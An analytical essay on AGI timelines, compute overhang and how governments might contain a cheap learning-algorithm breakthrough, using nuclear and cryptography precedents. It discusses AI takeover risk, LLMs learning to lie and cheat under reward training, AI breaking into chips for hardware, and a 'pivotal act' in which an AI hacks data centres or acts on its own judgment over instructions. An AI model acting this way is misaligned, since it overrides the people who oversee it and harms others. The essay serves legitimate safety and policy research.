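In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He thought early AGI would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

Hadshar and Lintz wrote a fuller version that year, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, although neither was fully convinced by it. A gradual takeoff gives governments time to react and lets developers use each generation of AI to help align the next. They argue that it is more likely to happen early, while there is little spare hardware and only a handful of leading companies, all Western and mostly willing to talk about the risks. They also think a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very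 powerful systems, so it could make sense to accept a shorter wait before takeoff in exchange for a longer takeoff.

One reader estimated that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. On those figures, hurrying is right only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. Another reader thought a later month was worth ten times as much for alignment research. But a third objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

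Altman's later plans fitted badly with his argument. In early 2024 he was reportedly trying to raise up to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips, according to Lovely in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. Even 1 per cent of that would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips mean a larger overhang, and *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that they make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach and give small, possibly less careful projects a better chance.

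If the missing piece is an idea, hurrying to build bigger LLMs doesn't reduce the overhang, because the new method could run on the same chips. Only producing fewer chips or finding the idea sooner would reduce it.

A major drawback of finding the insight sooner is that it leaves less time to prepare. The benefit, having fewer chips available when the insight arrives, has probably shrunk. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could already run perhaps 16 million human-level minds. Another doubling would allow 32 million, but few defences would work against 16 million and fail against 32 million. An extra year of research on reward functions might matter more than avoiding that doubling. The case for speed is stronger if each mind needs thousands of chips, but takeoff would then be less sudden anyway.

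Hadshar and Lintz warn that a moratorium on large training runs would add directly to the overhang. This is plausible for LLMs, since developers could jump to much larger runs as soon as it ended. The overhang for a new method depends on the number of chips. A moratorium would slow that overhang's growth if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't train anything bigger, but would make little difference if they kept buying chips to run existing models.

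A moratorium would also miss the research that worries Byrnes most, because he expects it to need very little compute. It might push talented people into that research, but it would delay the LLMs that could help find the missing idea. If advanced AI will arrive late and suddenly, a limit on chip production makes more sense than a limit on training. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz thought it would also be easier to arrange, because chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain and a few participants could slow production for everyone.

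### Three options from 2010

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what to do about a late, sharp takeoff long before LLMs existed. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg mentioned slowing the growth of hardware and building institutions that could limit arms races and the spread of a breakthrough. He saw little chance of either. "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" he asked. Most people would also not expect the breakthrough, so they would have little reason to maintain expensive protections against it.

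Another option was to remove the software limit before much surplus hardware had built up. Sandberg thought this was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. Investors are now paying billions of dollars for attempts, but the surplus he hoped to avoid may already exist. Byrnes thinks inventing the next paradigm is part of the problem.

The last option was to develop whole brain emulation first. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) describes this as scanning a human brain and running a one-to-one model of its function on a computer, which was far beyond the capabilities of the time. Sandberg thought an emulation would be easier to keep friendly than an AI, and that people could speed up its development by working on scanning and neuroscience. But the project might get stuck on the neuroscience while computers improved, and would then produce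 its own overhang. It might also reveal how brains think and so trigger AI development. In 2010 Sandberg regarded that as relatively good news, because an early AI would have little spare hardware, but today it would be the sudden discovery that Byrnes fears.

### Should researchers publish?

If progress towards AGI comes from published work on toy models, as Byrnes expects, a paper that brings the missing idea closer shortens the time left for preparation. Publishing the complete method would let many other groups repeat the work. A group with a long lead that kept its algorithm secret could use the extra time to test carefully, although Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

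But secrecy prevents outsiders from assessing the risk or doing safety research on the new method, as he acknowledges. Yann LeCun's warning that researchers easily fool themselves without outside checks applies to claims about safety as well as performance. A secret project could also give its owners a decisive strategic advantage.

Before the discovery, the case for publishing is fairly strong. Thousands of people work on learning algorithms, most of their ideas lead nowhere, and if one researcher withholds an idea, someone else may soon publish it. The case for withholding is much stronger when a method suddenly works far better than its inventors expected. They will know this before anyone else, and a few months may be most of the time available for testing. Research groups could decide now what kind of result would make them stop publishing and whom they would tell.

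Greenblatt allowed that Byrnes, a safety researcher, might be unable to defend his views fully because the details could help someone build the dangerous kind of AI. That would be a good reason to withhold them, but readers can't tell whether a withheld argument exists. Work on sympathy and approval is safer to publish than work on how the cortex learns, because a learner could be powerful without sympathy or a desire for approval. It still carries some risk, since it might also reveal how to produce curiosity.

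Byrnes also worries about campaigns to pause AI, because they focus on LLMs. Someone developing a more powerful successor can tell the campaigners, "I don't like LLMs either!" He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes they are sincere, and expects them to convince their colleagues and regulators too.

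He imagines campaigners answering that people have warned about advanced AI in general terms since Alan Turing, 75 years ago, and that hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems the public could see and use. He has no good reply to this. A campaign that mentioned only future inventions might lose its audience.

The campaign's effect probably depends on what campaigners say is wrong with LLMs. Calling them unreliable and wasteful helps advertise any company that promises something better. The objection that companies are building minds they can't control applies even more strongly to a better successor. Byrnes thinks general outreach about AI risk is worthwhile. He expects it to delay AGI only slightly, but it also brings people into safety research.

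### Preparing for early or late AGI

Forethought also compares the value of preparing for each of its three dates for fully automated AI research, 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is and asks how much good people could do if it were the right one. For work on preventing an AI takeover,

$$\text{value} = \text{reduction in risk} \times \text{value of a future without a takeover}$$

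For work on improving what happens afterwards, such as preventing a small group from seizing power,

$$\text{value} = \text{improvement in that future} \times \text{chance of avoiding a takeover}$$

Two people at Forethought estimated the value of a future without a takeover. Both gave 2035 the highest value, 29 per cent above 2027 in one estimate and 54 per cent above it in the other. They rated 2027 lower because of a greater risk that a few people take control, and 2045 lower mainly because they think China is then more likely to lead, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does. They stress that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

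They conclude that experienced people who can work on takeover risk immediately should focus on early AGI, and that donors should focus on AGI arriving closer to 2035, since money takes time to spend well. They think humanity has the best chance of avoiding a takeover if AGI arrives around 2045, so people who want to improve the future after AGI should tentatively focus on dates like that.

That last judgement depends on several things. If AGI comes later, there is more time for research and for the safety field to grow, and Forethought expects a slower takeoff. But the note also says that present methods "might be unusually safe", because LLMs learn a great deal about human values from text, whereas an AI trained from scratch to win games like StarCraft would not. AGI is more likely to be built with these methods if it comes early.

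If AGI arrives late and suddenly, there is no slower takeoff, and the worry about a less safe method applies in full. The extra years still help, but only if people spend them on the right kind of AI. A late and sudden arrival could therefore reverse Forethought's conclusion that later AGI is safer, which would change much of its advice about late AGI.

| For AGI around 2045 | If takeoff is gradual | If takeoff is sudden |
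|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI takeover | Probably lower than with early AGI | Possibly higher |
| Who works to prevent it | Governments and many others, after some warning | Mostly people who started without a warning |
| Improving the future after AGI | More valuable than for earlier dates | Less valuable, because a takeover is more likely to prevent that future |
| When donors should spend | Partly during takeoff, on human-level AI workers | Before the discovery |

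Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80 per cent if takeoff is gradual and 40 per cent if it is sudden. Any improvement to the future after AGI is then worth half as much in the sudden case, while the risk of takeover is three times as high (60 per cent rather than 20). A sudden takeoff would change Forethought's estimates of human power grabs less. One estimator put the chance of a coup in an American-led world at 22 per cent for 2027 and 7 per cent for 2045, partly because takeoff would be slower in 2045. Using 22 per cent for both dates would raise the overall chance of extreme concentration of power in 2045 by only about five percentage points.

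The advice on spending changes the most. Forethought says that the resources of the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, have grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued for 20 years, they would reach between seven and 87 times their current size. In a gradual takeoff, donors could save much of this money until they could see the danger, then hire AI workers to deal with it. In a sudden takeoff, they might still be saving when it was too late, so they should fund research steadily from now on.

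Byrnes argues against trying to build AGI from LLMs before anyone finds the alternative, even if present methods are unusually safe. He doesn't think LLMs can reach AGI, and if they could, he would expect those AGIs to invent the more dangerous kind. He also thinks developers would probably get LLMs to AGI by relying more on rewards and continual learning and less on imitating people, which would remove most of what makes LLMs safe. His argument that the AGIs would invent the dangerous kind is the weakest of the three, because a world with AGI would have much more help in preparing for the new method. He replies that this help would be enough only if the AGIs were wiser and better at cooperating than people are.

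### Work that is useful in either case

Some of this disagreement makes no difference to what researchers should do next. Byrnes believes that training on checkable tasks already makes LLMs lie and cheat more, so studying how rewards produce such behaviour is useful for both today's models and brain-like ones. Better sandboxes are also useful for both, especially if the tests allow for an AI that learns during testing. Stronger computer security is useful for both as well, since any AI trying to get more hardware would look for chips it could break into.

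Forethought points out that people who prepare for early AGI also build a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. The switch will be easier if some of them learn neuroscience and reinforcement learning now, because a sudden takeoff would leave no time to train them. Even if LLMs reach AGI first, someone may still have to choose a reward function for the kind of AI that comes next.

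## What could governments do after a cheap breakthrough?

Suppose a 15-person start-up has a program that can learn any subject and has begun to beat experts at some of them. If Byrnes's guess about training is right, ten H100 chips could train a new copy in 23 days for about $18,000 at September 2026 rental prices. The chips would use roughly as much electricity as ten American homes. Strangers could reproduce the method from a paper of ordinary length.

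While only the start-up knows the method, a government has to find out about it and then persuade or compel one small group. After a leak, the government has to deal with everyone who can read the paper and rent ten chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

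### Would the rules of 2026 reach a small group?

Lawmakers usually identify advanced AI by its training compute, because a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AI would take 1/500 of the European threshold, or 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

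AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines the Californian law together with similar ones in New York and Illinois. The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even if they applied to the start-up, it could probably continue its work as long as it filed the required documents.

Politicians are also under pressure to leave small companies alone. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models above $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His complaint is fair if small developers are harmless, but a cheap breakthrough would make one of them dangerous. To cover that developer, the threshold would have to be at least 500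 times lower than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which Sacks already thinks is too low.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act would have the least effect on a start-up. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a sponsor of the July version says it covered only a "handful of companies". That version's requirements also varied with the developer's size. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

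The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But Byrnes expects the new AI to become superintelligent before its makers release anything, in which case the requirement would not yet have applied.

The SAFE AI Act fits Byrnes's scenario better. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. But nobody would send an evaluator to a company whose method looked unimportant. The bill's emergency halting orders could be more useful, because the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue them almost immediately and could use it without an evaluator already at the company. Someone would still have to alert the Secretary, and the legal definition of a dangerous model would have to cover one that took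 very little compute. Most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months, and Byrnes expects the whole takeoff to last two years at most.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters names six companies that agreed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. An auditor at Google won't learn what 15 people at a start-up are doing. The Accord could help if one of the six made the discovery itself or bought the start-up, which isn't unlikely given how much money they have.

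### Would the companies with the most chips stay ahead?

A government might accept that everyone will eventually have the new AI if the companies it already supervises have much better versions. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this often happens when AI gets cheaper. Training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe a model's performance $p$ as

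$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent, $f_h$ gives the compute that the money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance that the compute produces. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$.

Either improvement has an "access effect", meaning that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. It also has a "performance effect", meaning that the same money buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore get new abilities before smaller developers do. Governments can watch those few companies and prepare before the abilities spread.

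When an AI ability is expensive to train at first, governments can have years before it becomes cheap. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every two years and that the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends cut costs about 3.6-fold each year. At that rate, an ability that first cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million between three and four years later, and $18,000 after nearly nine years. Governments would not have those years if the ability cost $18,000 from the start.

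The calculation also assumes that everyone can use the better algorithm. While the start-up keeps its method secret, Google's chips can run only the old methods, so its advantage in hardware may help it very little. A leak would restore that advantage. If each copy needs ten chips, a company with 500,000 chips could run 50,000 copies while the start-up ran one. Publication would multiply the number of dangerous groups, but it would also put the supervised companies back in the lead. That gives a government a reason to oppose secrecy, but only if it trusts those companies to control what they build.

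Even a large lead may not protect anyone. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose much of their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't do much better. Some kinds of harm may have a similar ceiling. If a modest superintelligence can design a pandemic, a cleverer one in other hands helps only if it can stop the pandemic. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can deal with the worst risks "at least for a time". With training this cheap, that time might end as soon as the first outsider finishes a training run after the leak.

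### What secrecy did for the atomic bomb

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish measurements of the neutrons uranium gives off when it splits. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was too high but correctly implied that a chain reaction was possible. That month, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a new kind of explosive.

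American physicists had more success at withholding results once the war had begun. In 1940 journal editors agreed to send papers on uranium to a committee under Gregory Breit, who asked authors to delay publication until the war was over. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for building a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was evidently impure and got a discouraging result. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was always scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

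In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Other governments could similarly suspect a secret AI breakthrough if several well-known researchers on learning algorithms suddenly stopped publishing.

Secrecy about the atomic bomb worked during the war partly because knowing the idea wasn't enough to build one. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people and built enormous factories to produce the material for a few bombs. The Soviet Union had excellent spies and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. A cheap learning algorithm wouldn't need such factories, so whoever stole it could use it within weeks.

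### Could a government classify an algorithm?

American law makes it hard to impose secrecy on private AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications, but a start-up can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Under the usual rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

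The Atomic Energy Act is unusual because it makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for learning algorithms, but it would have to define which ones the law covered, and a precise definition could reveal the algorithm it wanted to keep secret.

A law of that kind might also fail in court or in practice. In March 1979 the government got a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published much the same information. The injunction had delayed publication by about six months, and few readers could have used the information.

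Even if nobody leaks a secret method, other people can discover it independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a British mathematician at the intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977, and it became known as RSA. Secrecy had kept the method from the public for four years, at a time when hardly anyone was looking for it. Thousands of people now work on learning algorithms, and once they hear that somebody has succeeded, they will know that there is something to find.

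### The Bernstein case and export controls

The American government also tried to control cryptography through export law. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. Posting it on the internet, where foreigners could download it, counted as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. An appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The full appeal court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000 and the rehearing never took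 place. The case therefore produced no binding ruling, and a future government could argue that a program able to produce a superintelligence is more dangerous than Snuffle.

Supporters of PGP, another encryption program, found an easier way around the rules. They printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally, and had volunteers abroad scan it back into a computer. A short learning algorithm would fill fewer pages than PGP did.

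The rules did have some effect. For most of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption to stay within the law. Export controls can slow down companies that sell products even when they can't stop the mathematics from spreading, but after a cheap breakthrough the mathematics would be the dangerous part.

Export control might still be useful before publication. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so officials could order a company to restrict who sees the method. They could also control a trained model's weights, which are much larger than the algorithm. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Controlling weights achieves little if a rival can train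 its own model in three weeks.

### The pause in cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026, the US government tried to restrain AI research into code-breaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA, which breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed. One fear was that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

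*The New York Times* reported that the NSA also wanted any further research to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei calls it unclear whether every company complied, but two unnamed people told Reuters that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The same people said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for some researchers in the industry, let the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first, and require companies to make it harder for customers to attack encryption with their models.

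In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause.

Some of this is encouraging for a government that hopes to contain an AI breakthrough. The companies reported the discovery themselves and apparently stopped work without a court order or a new law. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

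The conditions were unusually good, though. The agency dealt with three large American companies that it already knew, and all of them understood that broken encryption was its responsibility. A start-up with a strange learning algorithm might not think to call the government or know whom to call.

The separate discoveries also suggest that a breakthrough would be hard to keep secret. Two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, so a third group could probably do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of that lead.

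The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, is more moderate. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. People also trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it.

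Her argument about borders applies just as well to a learning algorithm, but her argument about testing applies less well. People can respond to a weakness in a cipher by switching to a different one, and replacements for the ciphers now in doubt already exist. If someone finds a way to train a superintelligence, there may be no replacement for the things it threatens. Further research would then help defenders only if they learned from it how to control the AI, and much of it would just make the AI stronger.

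### Taking over the leading project

If a government learned of the start-up's method before anyone else, it could buy the company or take control of it, move the work to a secure site, and use its lead for testing. Byrnes thinks any deliberate slowdown would have to take roughly this form and would gain months at best.

The law is a smaller obstacle here than for classification, since the founders may well agree to sell. Forcing them to sell would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and direct scarce supplies, but Congress did not write it for taking over a learning algorithm.

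Governments have merged secret projects before. In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to combine their work on the atomic bomb. The British scientists who then moved to American laboratories included Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

A bigger project can do more safety work in a month, but more people can give the secret away. Suppose that $n$ people understand the method and that each has the same independent chance $q$ of leaking it in any month. The chance that it stays secret for $t$ months is

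$$P = (1 - q)^{nt}$$

If $q$ is 1 per cent, 15 people have an even chance of keeping the secret for four and a half months, and 100 people for only three weeks. If careful vetting reduced $q$ to 0.1 per cent, 100 people would have an even chance of keeping it for about seven months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how quickly a merger could use up the lead it was meant to protect. The Manhattan Project limited leaks by telling most of its workers very little, but safety researchers can't work that way if they have to judge what goals the AI has learned.

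The project would also need an existing literature on reward functions and a set of tests for a machine that keeps learning, so that its team could work through them during the months of its lead. Without them, the team would use up its lead working out which questions to ask. Success would create a different danger because it would give a few officials a decisive strategic advantage.

### Lower thresholds and controls on chips

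A government could lower its compute threshold to $10^{22}$ FLOP, which would cover Byrnes's guess. A single H100 can do that much calculation in under four months, so the rule would apply to university departments and thousands of ordinary companies. Together, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do the calculation for the start-up's training run in slightly more than a second. The regulator would have to pick the dangerous project out of a vast number of harmless ones.

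Registering chips wouldn't help much either. Millions of AI chips are in use, and a group that needs ten could rent them from a cloud company and look like any other small customer. Cloud companies could check what their customers run, but a new algorithm may not match anything on their list of suspicious programs.

Limits on consumer chips have a poor record. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip to China, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a slower version that met the rules. In 2021 Nvidia tried to stop people from using its gaming chips to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum by halving the chips' mining speed. A few weeks after the first of these chips went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. By May 2022 miners had a program that defeated it on later chips too. People trying to get hold of a superintelligence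 would have a stronger motive to defeat such limits than miners seeking ordinary profits.

All of this changes if the first version is inefficient. If Greenblatt is right about early versions, it might need 1,000 times Byrnes's figure, and training would then take 10,000 H100s for 23 days. That would exceed the European threshold and be very hard to hide. At the rates some researchers estimate for LLMs, efficiency improvements would take another five to seven years to cut the requirement to ten chips. Rules on data centres could be very valuable during those years, even though they would eventually stop working. A government can't know in advance which case it will face, so Byrnes's doubts are a weak reason to do without such rules.

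### A treaty that covers research

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it. Members would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training powerful AI on scattered or ordinary hardware. Officials would check compliance by inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers.

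The start-up would break this agreement if it didn't declare its training run. But with ten chips it wouldn't have to register its hardware, so inspectors would have no obvious reason to visit. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. With eight H100s, the start-up would need 29 days instead of 23. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective, and a method that needs so little compute is close to the worst case.

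That makes the ban on research more important, but it is also the part people dislike most. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see what a mathematician is thinking about. American courts would ask whether the ban was a prior restraint, as they did with Bernstein's program. A broad ban would stop much harmless work on statistics and neuroscience, while a narrow one would reveal which ideas were promising. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that he calls the idea a waste of time to discuss.

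Supporters of a ban can answer that it needn't stop everyone. Most researchers obey the law, want to publish and need a salary. If progress depends on thousands of them reading one another's papers, a ban on publishing would slow it a lot even if a few carried on in secret. That is a good argument until the discovery is made, but after that a single paper or stolen file can undo the ban, and the people willing to break the law no longer need a research community.

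Other countries might also cheat or refuse to join. This debate is older than LLMs. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses writers who wanted regulation to slow the development of intelligent machines and opponents who thought competition between countries would defeat it. The opponents sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman examines how intelligent software differs from those weapons. A cheap algorithm would be harder to control in one respect, because building a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large installations, while copying a program requires neither.

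Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a small laboratory can work on them. The convention that banned them took effect in 1975 without a system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. If other governments could miss a programme that large, they could also miss an AI project running on ten chips. Inspections would help, but they take a long time to arrange. Negotiators worked for about 12 years on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, and it took effect more than four years later.

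### Using the first system for defence

The owners of the first superintelligence could use it to protect everyone from later ones. Paul Christiano has suggested that AI systems with good goals could use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. By this he means unused opportunities to gain power, such as badly protected computers, cheap chips that nobody has bid for, and people who are easy to manipulate. If well-behaved AIs had already secured the computers and rented the chips, a later AI would find it harder to grow.

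Byrnes doubts that this could happen gradually enough. What counts as an opportunity depends on how clever the AI is, so defences that stop a mediocre AI may not stop a superintelligence. He imagines mediocre AGIs spreading through the economy for five years and taking every opportunity they can see. A superintelligence would then arrive and find a new set of opportunities. He argues that adding a few more stages in between wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough to let the newest AI crush the others.

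One remaining option is what people in AI safety call a pivotal act, a single drastic intervention that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. For example, the first system might break into the world's data centres and disable any project that used the method. Doing so without permission would be illegal almost everywhere, and other governments could reasonably treat it as an act of war. Byrnes regards pivotal acts as one of the few plausible ways to use AI for safety after such a discovery. His other suggestion is an AI with good motives that does what it thinks best instead of following instructions. Both would require an AI that people could trust with enormous power, which nobody yet knows how to build.

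More ordinary defences would also help. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the best models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The companies behind the cryptography findings are doing something similar. They told the government about the weaknesses early and are moving their own systems to newer standards, which they expect to finish doing in the first half of 2027. If the 90-day estimate is right, a Chinese model may be able to find the same weaknesses months before then. Even this speed is possible only because the American standards agency published the new standards in 2024, after eight years of work.

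### How many months could each option buy?

The estimates below are rough judgements based on these precedents. They assume that the discovery has already happened.

| Option | If ten chips are enough | If the first version needs a large data centre | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Weeks to about a year | Possibly several years | A law that covers private research, and an office that discoverers would think of calling |
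| Export control | Almost nothing once the method is public | Some months, mainly through chips and weights | Licensing rules that can survive a challenge in court |
| Taking over the leading project | A few months | Perhaps a year or two | Money or legal authority, a secure site, and safety tests ready to run |
| Compute thresholds and chip registration | Days or weeks | Up to five to seven years | A register of chips and a power to halt training |
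| International ban | A few months if already in force, otherwise nothing | Years if already in force | A treaty, inspectors and limits on research |
| Defensive use of the first system | Permanent safety or none | The same, with more time to prepare | An AI that people have good reason to trust |

If ten chips are enough, the months gained from each measure can't simply be added together. Classification and a government takeover both rely on the same secret, so a leak defeats both, and an export rule adds little time. If the first version needs a large data centre, the measures reinforce one another, because a rival would need both the secret and the hardware and might get only one.

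The office is the cheapest item on the list to set up now. The three companies knew to take their cryptographic findings to the NSA, which had specialists who could judge them. A small group with a learning algorithm would need an office with staff who could tell a real breakthrough from the many false claims they would receive. The group would also need a promise that the founders wouldn't lose their company by asking for help. Without that promise, they would have good reason to wait until they were sure, and by then most of the available months might be gone.
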